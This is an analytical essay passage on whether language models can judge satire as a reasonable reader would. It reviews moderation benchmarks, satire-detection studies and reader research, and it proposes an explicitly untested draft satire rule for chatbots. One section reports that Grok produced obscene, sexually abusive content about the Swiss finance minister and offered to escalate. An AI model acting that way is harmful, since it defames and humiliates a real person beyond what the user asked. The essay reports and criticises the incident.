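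GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, scored only 0.440 when given just the section titles. It caught every unlawful tweet, but did so by flagging about two thirds of all tweets. It scored 0.716 with separate questions and retrieved examples, but because both were introduced at once, the rise doesn't show how much the questions contributed. The open models allow a fairer comparison. On average they scored 0.534 with titles and 0.592 with separate questions, a modest gain. The choice of model mattered far more, with a gap of 0.309 between the best and worst on average. Gemma-4 26B did better with all six questions in one prompt than with each on its own.

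### What the scores mean for 10,000 posts

Suppose a platform runs Gemma-4 26B on 10,000 posts, of which 13%, or 1,300, are unlawful. At a recall of 0.740, the model flags about 960 of the unlawful posts and misses about 340. Only 44.5% of the posts it flags are unlawful, so it flags about 2,160 posts in total, including about 1,200 lawful ones.

The other systems make different mistakes. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma-4 E4B, by training it further on the labelled tweets. Its macro F1 of 0.741 is almost the same as the larger model's, but its precision is 0.702 and its recall is 0.431.

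| System | Unlawful posts caught | Unlawful posts missed | Lawful posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, six questions in one prompt, retrieved examples | 960 | 340 | 1,200 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 560 | 740 | 240 |
| GPT-5.5, separate questions, retrieved examples | 970 | 330 | 1,370 |
| GPT-5.5, section titles only | 1,300 | 0 | 5,470 |

A satirist would much prefer the fine-tuned model, which wrongly flags a fifth as many lawful posts as the larger model, while a target of abuse would prefer the larger one. The two have nearly the same macro F1, so before choosing one, a developer has to decide whether it is worse to flag lawful posts or to miss unlawful ones. Gnadt and colleagues recommend the models only for triage, where a human reviews whatever the model flags, and they value recall most for that purpose.

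How often a flag is wrong also depends on the share of posts that are unlawful. If 1% of 10,000 posts were unlawful and the prompted Gemma model made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch 74 of the 100 unlawful posts and flag nearly 1,400 lawful ones, so about 95% of its flags would be wrong.

Nobody counted how many of the wrongly flagged tweets were jokes. But one of the eight examples in the best fixed set is a joke, and it is labelled "True", meaning criminally relevant. The writer uses the scrambled word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda to tell another user that they must have learned grammar from him, then calls them a dim-witted cave child. The label follows from the scheme, since the tweet insults an individual and adds nothing to public debate. Still, it gives the model an example of comic imitation as an offence, and none of the six questions covers whether the comic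 form should make a difference. German prosecutors also usually pursue an insult only if the victim asks them to, and Mayor Holt might not object to the traffic cone post.

All the models ran with reasoning turned off and had to answer "True" or "False" immediately, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do if it worked through the argument first. The models also had no option to answer "unclear". When Gemma-4 26B received the questions separately and without examples, it asked for more information about roughly a fifth of the tweets, because a word like "they" didn't identify the target. The researchers could not score those responses and left them out. When the model was given examples with plain answers, it mostly answered "True" or "False". In a real moderation system, asking for more information would often have been the better response, so a policy built from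 such questions should allow "unclear" as an answer and send those posts to a person.

### Whether more legal detail helps

An earlier study of a different offence had suggested the opposite. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tested prompts on posts that might break section 130 of the German criminal code, which covers incitement to hatred. Gnadt and colleagues report that models given abstract legal information, such as the title of the offence, did better than models given concrete definitions and sub-questions. Even the better models barely matched laypeople who used a set of questions, and legal experts did much better.

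von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, studied the same offence and got much better results from sub-questions. Rulemapping turns a statute into a tree. For incitement, the post must stir up hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures, the target must be a protected group or one of its members, and the post must be likely to disturb the public peace. A language model answers a yes-or-no question at the end of each branch, with notes from legal commentaries and court decisions to help it. Software then combines the answers by fixed logic, so the model cannot find that a condition is missing and condemn the post anyway.

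One of the paper's examples is a post demanding that "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans, be wiped out and replaced. The post calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected group. But in von Cossel's analysis it isn't likely to disturb the public peace, because a majority doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. The verdict is therefore no. The answer about public peace depends on a fact about German society that isn't in the post, so the notes attached to each question matter a great deal.

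The test posts came from a dataset of 1,000 German posts introduced in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), on which Zufall also worked. Laypeople had labelled each post by answering 15 questions about it. On the 868 posts where both annotators agreed on the outcome, the three best models reached a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89 with the tree. Without it, their precision was 0.34 to 0.49. Putting all the definitions and their logic into one long prompt did not reliably help, which fits Ludwig's finding. Von Cossel attributes the difference to what he calls scope drift, in which a model confuses offensive content with illegal content. For example, most models without the tree flagged posts about Holocaust denial, although a different part of section 130 covers that and the task had excluded it.

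There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. They exclude the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed, which removed many of the hard cases. On the 102 posts that a legal expert had checked, the best model's precision fell to 0.62, though only nine of those posts were unlawful, so a single mistake changes the scores a lot. The tree also failed badly with some models. GPT-5 mini found just 14% of the unlawful posts, because one wrong "no" to a required question clears a post regardless of the other answers. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and used a commercial version of the method.

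It is also unclear why the tree helped so much when separate questions did so little for Gnadt and colleagues, who also let software work out the verdict. The different offences and models may be part of the explanation, and so may preparation. The tree's developer spent about three hours building it and another four or five improving it on some 50 trial posts, whereas each of the six insult questions came with only a sentence or two of definition. Anyone using this method for satire should therefore set aside time for trial cases, and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

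### A parody test that awards marks

A second design, based on copyright law, uses a score instead of yes-or-no answers. Its legal basis is *Deckmyn en Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In January 2011, Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at the city of Ghent's New Year reception. The cover imitated that of a 1961 comic book, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent was throwing the coins, and the people picking them up wore veils or had dark skin. The comic artist's heirs sued for copyright infringement.

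Under the CJEU's test, a parody must evoke an existing work with noticeable differences and express humour or mockery. The heirs argued for further conditions, such as a requirement to ridicule the original, but the court refused to add any. A parody need not have originality beyond the noticeable differences, name its source or comment on the original work.

A parody that meets the definition can still lose, because a national court must also strike a fair balance between the copyright holders' interests and the parodist's freedom of expression, considering all the circumstances. If the calendar did convey a racist message, the heirs had a legitimate interest in keeping the comic book from being associated with it. The CJEU left that question to the Belgian court. National courts also decide whether a parody is different enough from the original and whether it is funny or mocking, as the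 European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The ruling therefore requires much the same open-ended weighing that the German scheme leaves out.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, try to automate the whole test, including the balance. Their system, PSALM, was developed at Maastricht University and uses a language model to judge whether one text copies too much from another. Its parody evaluator gives the model both texts and five tasks:

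- how clearly the new text evokes the original;
- how far it transforms the original;
- how humorous it is;
- how strongly it mocks or criticises something;
- whether the copying is proportionate and free of discrimination against protected groups.

The model rates each criterion on a five-level scale, then gives an overall score from 0 ("no parody") to 1 ("strong parody"). Under the prompt's instructions, the model gives most weight to evocation and transformation, less to humour and mockery, and least to fair balance.

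These weights fit the ruling poorly. *Deckmyn* requires a parody to evoke an existing work, however funny it is, but a weighted score lets a high rating on one task make up for a low rating on another. The ruling also requires either humour or mockery, whereas PSALM rates them separately and could mark down a text that is funny but criticises nothing. The low weight on fair balance is the biggest problem. A clever, recognisable and racist calendar could score well on the first four tasks and lose little on the fifth, even though the racism might decide the case in court. Scharrenberg and Sun explain that fair balance only limits the scope of the exception. That is a good reason to apply it as a separate check after the others rather than give it a low weight.

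No lawyers checked the scores. Scharrenberg and Sun wrote five pairs of texts for each evaluator, one for each level of the scale, and ran each pair five times with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Every evaluator gave a score within 0.1 of the intended one at least 92% of the time. This shows that the model can recognise the researchers' own idea of a strong or weak parody, which is much easier than predicting a court's decision. They say that legal experts still need to validate how the scores relate to infringement. The main experiment, on translated Dutch literature from before 1900, did not test the parody evaluator much either, because the texts weren't chosen to include parodies.

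Even a validated version would cover only part of what a satire policy needs. It requires an original text for comparison, which a mock press release in a generic official style doesn't have. It also addresses only copyright. The mayor of Ghent was not a party to the *Deckmyn* case, and a high parody score would not have shown whether the calendar defamed him.

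## Testing whether people and models can judge as a reasonable reader would

Lawyers can check whether a model has applied a legal definition correctly. But the reasonable reader stands for an ordinary person, so a developer who wants a model to judge like a reasonable reader also needs to know how ordinary people read. Experiments and surveys suggest that many people miss the point of satire more often than courts assume a reasonable reader would.

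### How people read satire

Norman Lear, who created the 1970s American television comedy *All in the Family*, meant viewers to laugh at its bigoted character Archie Bunker. In 1974 the social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a study of two groups of viewers, teenagers and adults. According to Longreads' summary, both prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers found the show funny, but most of the prejudiced viewers did not see it as satire. They sided with Archie, thought he won his arguments and saw nothing wrong with his racial slurs.

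Presumably these viewers knew that Archie was a character but misunderstood whom the programme was mocking. A reader of Councillor Grubb's pest-control notice could make the same mistake and laugh at the minority instead of at Grubb. A survey that asked only whether readers believed a false statement or found the notice funny would not detect this mistake.

LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, found something similar with *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit. The 332 participants found him about equally funny whatever their politics, but conservatives were more likely to say he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

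Not every study has found such a pattern. Johnson's master's thesis, *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (1976), compared Jewish and non-Jewish high-school students' opinions of *All in the Family* with their scores on a dogmatism scale. The results supported none of its hypotheses. One inconclusive thesis is weak evidence against the other two studies, but it is a reason not to assume that readers' prejudices always predict how they will take a joke.

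Mistaking satirical news for fact is closer to what libel courts worry about. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, used a panel that answered 12 surveys over six months in 2019, covering 120 falsehoods from widely seen political content, 48 of them from satirical news. An appreciable number of Americans in the panel believed the claims that began as satire, though fewer than believed the other falsehoods.

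The result does not show how many people misread a satirical article, because some may believe a claim that began as a joke after a friend repeated it as news, without having seen the original. The false belief does the target the same damage either way. The difference matters more to a court, which asks how a reader would understand the publication itself.

### Describing readers or telling them how to read

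Whether the law should imagine a reader who catches irony that many real readers miss depends on what sort of standard "reasonable" is. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes a long-running debate on this question. Some scholars think the standard describes what people actually do or believe, others think it prescribes what they ought to do, and a third group thinks it mixes the two. Judge Learned Hand leaned towards prescription in a 1932 negligence case, writing that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure".

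Judges in satire cases mix describing how people read with telling them how they should. They justify their decisions by what readers would understand, but neither the Texas court in *New Times v. Isaacks* nor the English judges in the *Neighbours* case counted people who stop reading early as reasonable, and many real readers do stop early. When people don't read the way these courts say they should, the courts leave the target to bear the harm.

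If the test is purely descriptive, a survey could settle how a reasonable reader would understand a text. Arbel recalls that Chief Justice John Roberts, in a case about the wording of a statute, suggested that the most useful method would be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English". If the test is prescriptive, such a poll would show only how far real readers fall short of the ideal reader.

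A developer could reasonably use a different version of the reasonable reader for each job. A chatbot about to write a believable accusation against Mayor Holt should consider how real readers will take it, because their mistakes will harm her. There is more reason to assume a careful reader when a classifier decides whether a satirist's post stays up, because otherwise the least attentive readers would determine what everyone else may see.

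Judges usually have to guess how ordinary people read. Arbel's example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), about a humorous television advertisement that offered a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have understood it as a real offer. Arbel asks what tools the judge had for knowing how the teenagers Pepsi was addressing would understand the advertisement.

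Asking people to imagine the reasonable person does not solve this problem. Arbel cites research in which people judging someone else's harmful conduct relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the legal standard. The Australian researcher Roy Baker found a different error when he asked how news reports affect reputations. People tended to expect the ordinary person to think worse of a story's subject than they did themselves. Both findings suggest that a survey about satire should ask people what they understood rather than what they think someone else would understand.

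### Models in place of a panel

Recruiting hundreds of readers for every disputed joke would be slow and expensive, so language models would be useful if they could stand in for them. Patel and colleagues tested models on a broader kind of legal judgment, asking 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many weeks late a building project can reasonably run. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the others estimated the ideal amount so that the researchers could check whether the models' answers leaned towards an ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times and had to give a number without reasoning.

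The researchers concluded that the models broadly tracked human judgment. However, people and models differed in at least the overall distribution of their answers on 23 of the 25 questions. None of the three statistical tests found a difference on the other two, which asked how late a building project may run and how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports them. The table shows median answers to some of the questions on which the models favoured governments or companies more than people did, so these answers are not typical of the full set.

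| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

In the last row, the models' typical answer was nine times as long as the human one, so it is hard to accept Patel and colleagues' claim that the two were never "wildly divergent."

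The models also agreed with one another more than people did. The paper gives the typical distance from the median answer for 22 of the questions. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, more spread out on five and equally spread on four. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, as if the law had set a fixed rule.

Running a model repeatedly, or running several models, does not reproduce the disagreement among people, which would be a serious weakness in a panel of satire readers. Suppose 70 out of 100 people recognise a mock report about Mayor Holt as a joke and 30 believe it. A model asked 100 times whether the report is a joke might say yes every time. Its answer would match the majority's, but a developer who wants to protect the mayor needs to know that 30 people believed the report.

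The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white people, men, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree, by between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions, which left little room for the models' answers to match one group much better than another. Satire may divide readers more sharply, as the studies of Archie Bunker and Colbert suggest, and a model whose answers are closer to one group's could then make larger errors.

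The main limitation for satire is that all the questions required quantities as answers. Estimating a fair notice period, for example, takes rough knowledge of what landlords do and what tenants expect. Success at that is weak evidence that a model can recognize an unreliable speaker in a spoof and work out what the writer means instead. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

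Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of people, to test judgments that depend more on the details of a situation. Earlier answers in a session can shift a model's later ones toward consistency or toward the result the researcher seems to want. Arbel therefore started a new session for each decision and randomly assigned it one version of the scenario. The scenarios were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

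In nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced several human habits that legal textbooks do not predict. They judged negligence more by what people usually do than by whether a precaution was worth its cost. They treated a lie about the basic nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than a lie about something that mattered more to the victim. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, which was closer to the judgments of ordinary consumers than to those of elite lawyers.

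The contract result is the most encouraging one for satire, because a model trained on so many legal texts might have been expected to answer as a lawyer would. But Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters, overestimating some effects and underestimating others. If the same is true of satire, a writer could use a model to predict that moving the first absurd detail nearer the top would fool fewer readers, but not to predict reliably whether the share fooled would fall from 40% to 30% or to 5%.

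### Working out what a text implies

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) tested whether models can work out what readers will take from a text. The benchmark contains 2,216 public claims that fact-checkers had investigated. In one example, a social media post gives accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. It encourages readers to conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes.

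Five models received each claim with a short description of its context. They stated how the likely reader would interpret the claim and chose the mechanism that made it misleading, such as fabrication, omission, exaggeration or an unsupported inference. Between 84% and 97% of their interpretations fully matched the reference answer in meaning. They did much worse at choosing the mechanism, with macro F1 scores from 0.17 to 0.52. Claude Fable 5 had the best result on both tasks.

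OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence from the fact-checkers' articles, and a model, apparently the same one, drafted the reference interpretations. Human annotators checked and corrected the drafts, and about a third of the claims received a second check. The interpretations did not come from a sample of readers, so a score of 97% means that a model nearly always agreed with an edited guess about what readers would think. The benchmark cannot detect a mistaken idea of how people read if models and annotators share it.

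GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the five models tested. In classifying a message's purpose, it scored 0.97 on persuasive messages and 0.96 on distortive ones, while no other model scored above 0.62 on persuasive messages or 0.83 on distortive ones. It may have had an advantage because it helped to prepare the answers, but that cannot explain all the results, since Claude Fable 5 scored higher on interpretations.

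The claims were also easier to interpret than much satire. A politician who posts an alarming figure while attacking an opponent's economic policy usually wants readers to blame the opponent, and the models received a description of that context. A satirist, however, may praise a mayor for protecting potholes to criticise her for leaving them unrepaired. The benchmark also contained only 63 claims labelled as not misleading, and the models were poor at recognising them, with a best F1 score of 0.39 for that class. A model that mislabels innocent claims as misleading could also interpret jokes uncharitably.

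*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on published satirical news, using 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian site. Each model had to name the real event, person or habit that an article was mocking and explain how the satire worked, and could search the web before answering.

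Four small open models scored between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 for naming the target, and they often repeated the articles' invented people and events as if they were real. On 100 of the Australian articles, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 4.1 and 4.5 for naming the target and nearly 5 for the explanation. These results suggest that the larger models are good at finding the message in a comic article, even when the joke is about Australian life.

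One version of the prompt borrowed the idea of an unreliable narrator from literary criticism. The model had to identify the type of narrator, what the narrator said on the surface, what the author meant and how the gap between the two created the satire. This improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons, but the two GPT-5.6 models already scored too highly to gain much. A prompt with the same four steps but no literary terms worked at least as well in most cases, so the benefit seems to come from splitting up the task. German judges split it up in a similar way when they write down a satire's message before assessing its form.

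The small models classified the narrator more accurately on *The Onion* than on *The Betoota Advocate*, by between 8 and 28 percentage points. They may know American satire better, but the two sites also differ in style and subject matter, and one site cannot represent a whole country. The small models also leaned towards particular labels, with Llama 3.1 calling 354 of the 500 Australian narrators naive and Mistral calling 295 of them mad. The GPT-5.6 models classified at least 95% of the narrators accurately, but the researchers did not run them on *The Onion*, so it is unclear whether they would show the same gap.

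Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave all of these marks without verified answers to compare the explanations with. As a check, the researchers scored 50 of Llama's responses. Their average marks roughly tracked Gemini's, but the researchers agreed poorly with one another about the quality of the explanations. A perfect 5 therefore reflects one model's opinion of another's explanation, and may partly reflect the answer's length and use of expected vocabulary.

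The models also had an advantage over a newspaper reader, because the task identified the articles as satirical. Farah's customers had no such help when they saw the *Esquire* post.

### Telling satire from news

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models without this help. The researchers started with about 13,900 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites. People had labelled each sentence as satire or not. Because many Romanians abroad mix languages when they speak, the researchers used software to replace parts of the sentences with English, German, French or Italian. The models had to decide whether each sentence was satirical.

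GPT-6 Luna labeled 48.5% of the ordinary news sentences as satire but missed only 10.1% of the satirical ones. The rates were similar on the original Romanian, at 46.6% and 10.0%, so mixing languages was not the main cause. The older GPT-5 mini made the two errors more evenly, labeling 27.8% of the ordinary sentences as satire and missing 32.6% of the satirical ones.

If a policy exempts satire from its rules on false accusations, wrongly labeling a sentence as satire lets through an accusation that was meant seriously. False positives from an abuse classifier, by contrast, lead to the removal of harmless jokes. If 50 of 1,000 news sentences were satirical, a model with GPT-6 Luna's error rates would label about 506 of the 1,000 as satire, but only 45 of those would be satirical.

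These error rates should not be applied to whole articles, because the test removes most of what a reader would use. Each item is a single sentence, and the dataset replaces names of people, places and organisations with tags. One satirical item only describes an unnamed person as "contemplative". Nobody could recognise that as satire without the rest of the article. Hiding the names also rules out using the background knowledge that decided *Farah v. Esquire*, because whether an announcement is out of character depends on who made it.

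The researchers tested stronger models on 391 mixed-language sentences that human annotators had judged natural enough to keep. Macro F1 was 0.58 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.59 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.61 for the older GPT-5, and 0.62 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model. These small differences mean little because all 391 sentences came from 50 originals. But the lack of clear improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 suggests that many of the sentences don't contain the information needed to label them correctly. The annotators could see the original labels while they worked, so their judgments don't show whether people would have done better.

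Further training on labelled sentences raised Gemma 4 31B to 0.73. The model may have learned to recognise satire or to recognise the style of the satirical sites in the dataset. Smădu and colleagues mention earlier research in which models had relied on signs of the source rather than the satire itself. Recognising those sites' style would be of little use with a satirist who had never published before.

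The same doubt applies to a much better result with small trained classifiers. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, used 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satire and half misleading or manipulated content. The best classifier sorted 87.6% of them correctly, but it had trained on titles from the same collection and may have learned how particular forums word their titles. The test also included no ordinary posts, which far outnumber satire and fakes on real platforms.

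Models can also treat satire in their training data as fact. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources in English, French and Spanish. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won the elections. The paper's example of a failed answer said that Italy would send its Carabinieri, and added that the French and Italian leaders had a secret agreement called the "Rage" plan.

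Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting such misinformation, with accuracy falling by up to 20%. Most of these models are now out of date, and the questions also drew on misleading Reddit posts, so the figures do not measure how often current models mistake satire for fact. But the effect of brevity is worth testing again, because moderation systems often require a one-word verdict, as the GermEval study did.

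### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies gave people and models the same satirical text and asked what it would lead a reader to believe about its target. Patel and colleagues compared models with people, but on quantities. Gupta and colleagues used real satire, but did not ask a panel of readers how they understood it. A developer who replaced the reasonable reader with a model today would be assuming that results from one kind of test apply to the other.

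The experiment would need new texts that copy the important features of famous court cases, because a current model has probably read the judgments in those cases. Arbel points out that a model can repeat the judge's conclusion about the Pepsi advertisement without being able to judge how people would see a new advertisement. One pair of texts could be the sketch about Mayor Holt's trip to the moon with and without the £40,000. Another could be two versions of a mock council report, with the first absurd detail in the first paragraph of one and the ninth paragraph of the other.

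The panel would need to vary in age, education and politics, and include people who agree with the character being mocked. Each person would read one version of the piece and then say what had happened, which parts were true and whether they now thought less of the mayor. Repeating the questions after a few minutes would show whether the "time for reflection" that the D.C. Circuit allowed in *Farah* changes many minds. Some participants should see only the headline, because the judges in the *Neighbours* case excluded such readers without knowing how many there were.

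The models would have to predict the share of people who gave each answer, because a single verdict could hide a large minority who disagreed. A model might correctly predict that 12% of readers would believe Mayor Holt took the money. An American court might call those readers unreasonable and protect the sketch, but the developer would still have to decide whether 12% was too many for a chatbot that could easily leave out the bribe.

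## A draft rule for satire, worked through five requests

Nobody has run that experiment, but developers have to give their models some instructions about satire now. The draft rule below illustrates what a developer could build from the courts' questions. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it.

1. Is the target a real person whom readers could identify, or a group defined by a trait such as race, religion or disability? If neither, write the piece. If users want jokes about themselves, write those too.
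2. Would a reasonable reader who saw only the finished piece take a damaging fact about the target from it? If so, take that fact out, unless it is already well established.
3. What does the piece say without its comic form? Put the message in one plain sentence. If the sentence contains a damaging fact, go back to question 2. If it contains only contempt for a person or group, don't write the piece.
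4. Is the piece about the target's conduct or public role, or about intimate life or a protected trait? Mock conduct as harshly as the user likes. Leave out the rest unless the target has made it a public issue, and never sexually humiliate a real person. A character may voice contempt for a group only if the piece makes that character ridiculous.
5. Will the piece go to the target, or is it one of a series about the same person? If so, and the target is a private person, write only jokes the target would probably enjoy. If the target has asked the user to stop, write nothing.
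6. Is any answer still in doubt? If the piece is about how somebody uses public power, write it. If it is about a private person, leave out the doubtful part. Tell the user what you left out.

The reader in question 2 has not seen the request, because users copy stories out of the conversation. The one-sentence message comes from the German core and form test. The model should apply the questions to its own draft as well as to the request, since changing a line can often fix a draft.

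### An absurd news item about a mayor

A user asks for a news item in which Mayor Holt has spent the whole road budget on a gold statue of herself, which has sunk up to its chin in a pothole on Station Road. Nobody will believe the statue is real. The message is roughly "The mayor cares more about her image than about the road", which is an opinion about how she does her job. The model should write the item without a warning at the top or praise for local government at the end.

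An exact sum, or the name of a firm paid to cast the statue, could make readers think she had misused public money, as the £40,000 did in the moon sketch. Some people read only headlines, so the headline should include the statue's sinking.

An American court would probably dismiss a claim over this item. The Texas Supreme Court voted 8–0 to protect the *Dallas Observer*'s much less absurd story, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas high court finds satire not libelous*. A German judge would examine the message and the statue separately and find neither degrading. The mayor would start from a better position in Canada, where politicians don't have to prove actual malice. She would still need to show a damaging meaning, and the defence of fair comment would probably protect the opinion.

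### The same item as a wire-service report

Now the user wants the story "exactly as a news agency would write it, no jokes". In it, the council has moved £180,000 from road repairs to a bronze statue of the mayor. A spokesman defends the decision and an opposition councillor calls it regrettable. Every sentence could be true, and anyone who received the story by email would conclude that the mayor had spent public money on herself. The model should not write it in that form.

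The model can offer several alternatives. One is to keep the flat news-agency style but make the facts absurd, so that the statue is taller than the cathedral and the council has asked motorists to give way to its nose. The user still gets the deadpan tone, and anyone who wanted to pass the story off as real would have to rewrite it.

Another is to change the target. A vain mayor in an imaginary town works if the user wants to mock vain politicians or agency prose in general, but not if the user wants to mock Mayor Holt. If the imaginary mayor also neglects a Station Road, local readers will recognize Holt.

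The model could also add a cue that the piece is satire, such as a dateline of 31 June or a credit to the Pothole Press Association. This interferes least with the joke, but the user can easily delete it.

The law differs by jurisdiction mainly in what the mayor would have to prove. The Texas ruling requires officials to prove fault, and the user's written request for a version with no jokes would largely prove it, if the mayor's lawyers could obtain the conversation. In Canada she would not have to prove fault. In Germany the report would be a false allegation of fact, and the core and form test would not help the user because the report has no comic form to remove.

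### A sexual poem about a head of state

President Kessel, who governs an invented country, jails journalists. A user asks for a rhyming poem about his sex life, as filthy as possible.

No reader would mistake the poem for reporting. Its message, if it has one, is that Kessel persecutes the press, and the sexual lines add only humiliation. Under the draft rule, the model would leave those lines out, tell the user it had done so, and make the rest as savage as the user likes. For instance, Kessel could have a letter of the alphabet arrested in each verse, and the poem would stop using that letter, until only the letters of his own name are left.

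The three legal systems differ most on this request. An American court would probably protect the poem under *Hustler v. Falwell*, because nobody would take it as fact. In Germany, the first court to rule fully on Jan Böhmermann's poem about President Erdoğan objected to 18 of its 24 lines, according to The Local's *Hamburg court bans large parts of poem insulting Erdogan* (2017).

Etteldorf notes that the court objected to the sexual lines and also to the poem's use of existing prejudices against Turkish people and of insults especially offensive to Muslims. A model that checked only for sex would miss those lines, which is why the draft rule also mentions protected traits. A Canadian court would probably rule closer to the American position, because nobody would believe the sexual claims and mocking a president for being a tyrant doesn't involve a ground of discrimination, though lines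 about his religion might.

The draft rule therefore allows an American user less than American law would. The argument for the stricter rule is that a fixed limit on sexual humiliation is easy to apply and usually leaves the political joke intact. The Quebec Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about Mike Ward, a comedian who mocked a disabled boy. *Liberté d'expression et discrimination*, from the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, quotes the court's holding that Ward could have made his point, and even included the boy, without attacking the boy's dignity. The Supreme Court of Canada later overturned the decision. Comedians might add that judges are not the best people to decide which lines a joke needs, and they would be right about some jokes.

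A request much like this one has already led to a criminal investigation. On 10 March 2026, a user of X asked Grok, in German, for a vulgar "roast" of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister. Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) reports that Grok replied with obscenities about Keller-Sutter and how she does her job, then offered to go further or to mock someone else. According to von Wyl, the user was a pensioner who shared the result on X.

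Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. She wants prosecutors to examine whether the people responsible at X made Grok available knowing that others could use it to break the law, or even intending them to. The public prosecutor's office in Bern has opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* (von Wyl, 2026) describes the complaint as a clear break with the American understanding of free speech.

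Under the draft rule, Grok would have written harsh jokes about the minister's budgets and left out the sexual abuse. It also wouldn't have ended by offering to write a worse roast or mock someone else, since the pensioner had asked for only one vulgar roast.

### Twenty jokes about a classmate

A pupil asks for twenty jokes about Ellie Marsh, a girl in his year, to post in a group chat that she belongs to. He doesn't say what the jokes should be about. Ellie has no public role, and she will read the jokes.

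The model could write jokes that Ellie would enjoy, but it needs some information about her first. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rule against asking users to clarify their intent to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI wrote the rule for requests that might be illegal, and it makes some sense, because a bully can lie and an honest user may resent being questioned. Asking "Is it her birthday, and what does she like being teased about?" is different, because the answer changes what the model writes. If the pupil replies that everyone laughs at her skin, the model should not write jokes about Ellie, but it can offer some about the school canteen or the pupil himself.

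Twenty cruel jokes might be lawful in the United States, because they make no factual claims and a stalking law like Colorado's requires repeated messages and serious distress. A court may count the jokes as one message if the pupil posts them all at once, but posting one each school morning would make them a four-week campaign. The model can't determine which he plans to do.

Germany is stricter, because insult is an offence there and contempt unconnected with any issue gets almost no protection. In Canada, a discrimination claim would probably fail even if the jokes were about a disability. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ward v. Commission des droits de la personne* (2021) called making fun of a young disabled person's body "repugnant", but held that such mockery does not by itself incite others to detest the person's humanity. Ellie might have a claim for harassment or defamation instead.

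Sirota (2021) was not persuaded that Ward was fully responsible for what the boy's classmates did with his jokes. That doubt is reasonable for a comedian who performs to adults in a theatre, but it doesn't excuse a chatbot here, because the chatbot would be writing the jokes for the classmates to use.

### A monologue in a bigot's voice

A user writing a comedy revue wants a campaign speech for Councillor Grubb, a fictional politician who hopes to expel a real ethnic minority from the town. The speech has to express his contempt for them, so the question is whether it makes him ridiculous.

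The model can test its draft by writing down the message. "Grubb depends on the people he wants to expel" is a satirical message. If the model can only write "Grubb dislikes these people", it has written a speech for a bigot and needs to change the draft.

In a version that works, Grubb complains that the newcomers never do a day's work, but keeps breaking off because somebody from the minority needs him to move his car, sign for a parcel or take his heart pills. He needs no slurs. The interruptions should begin early and continue throughout, because a viewer may post any thirty seconds of the sketch. They also make the joke harder to miss than a silly voice would. Some viewers will still miss it, just as many prejudiced viewers of *All in the Family* thought Archie Bunker won his arguments.

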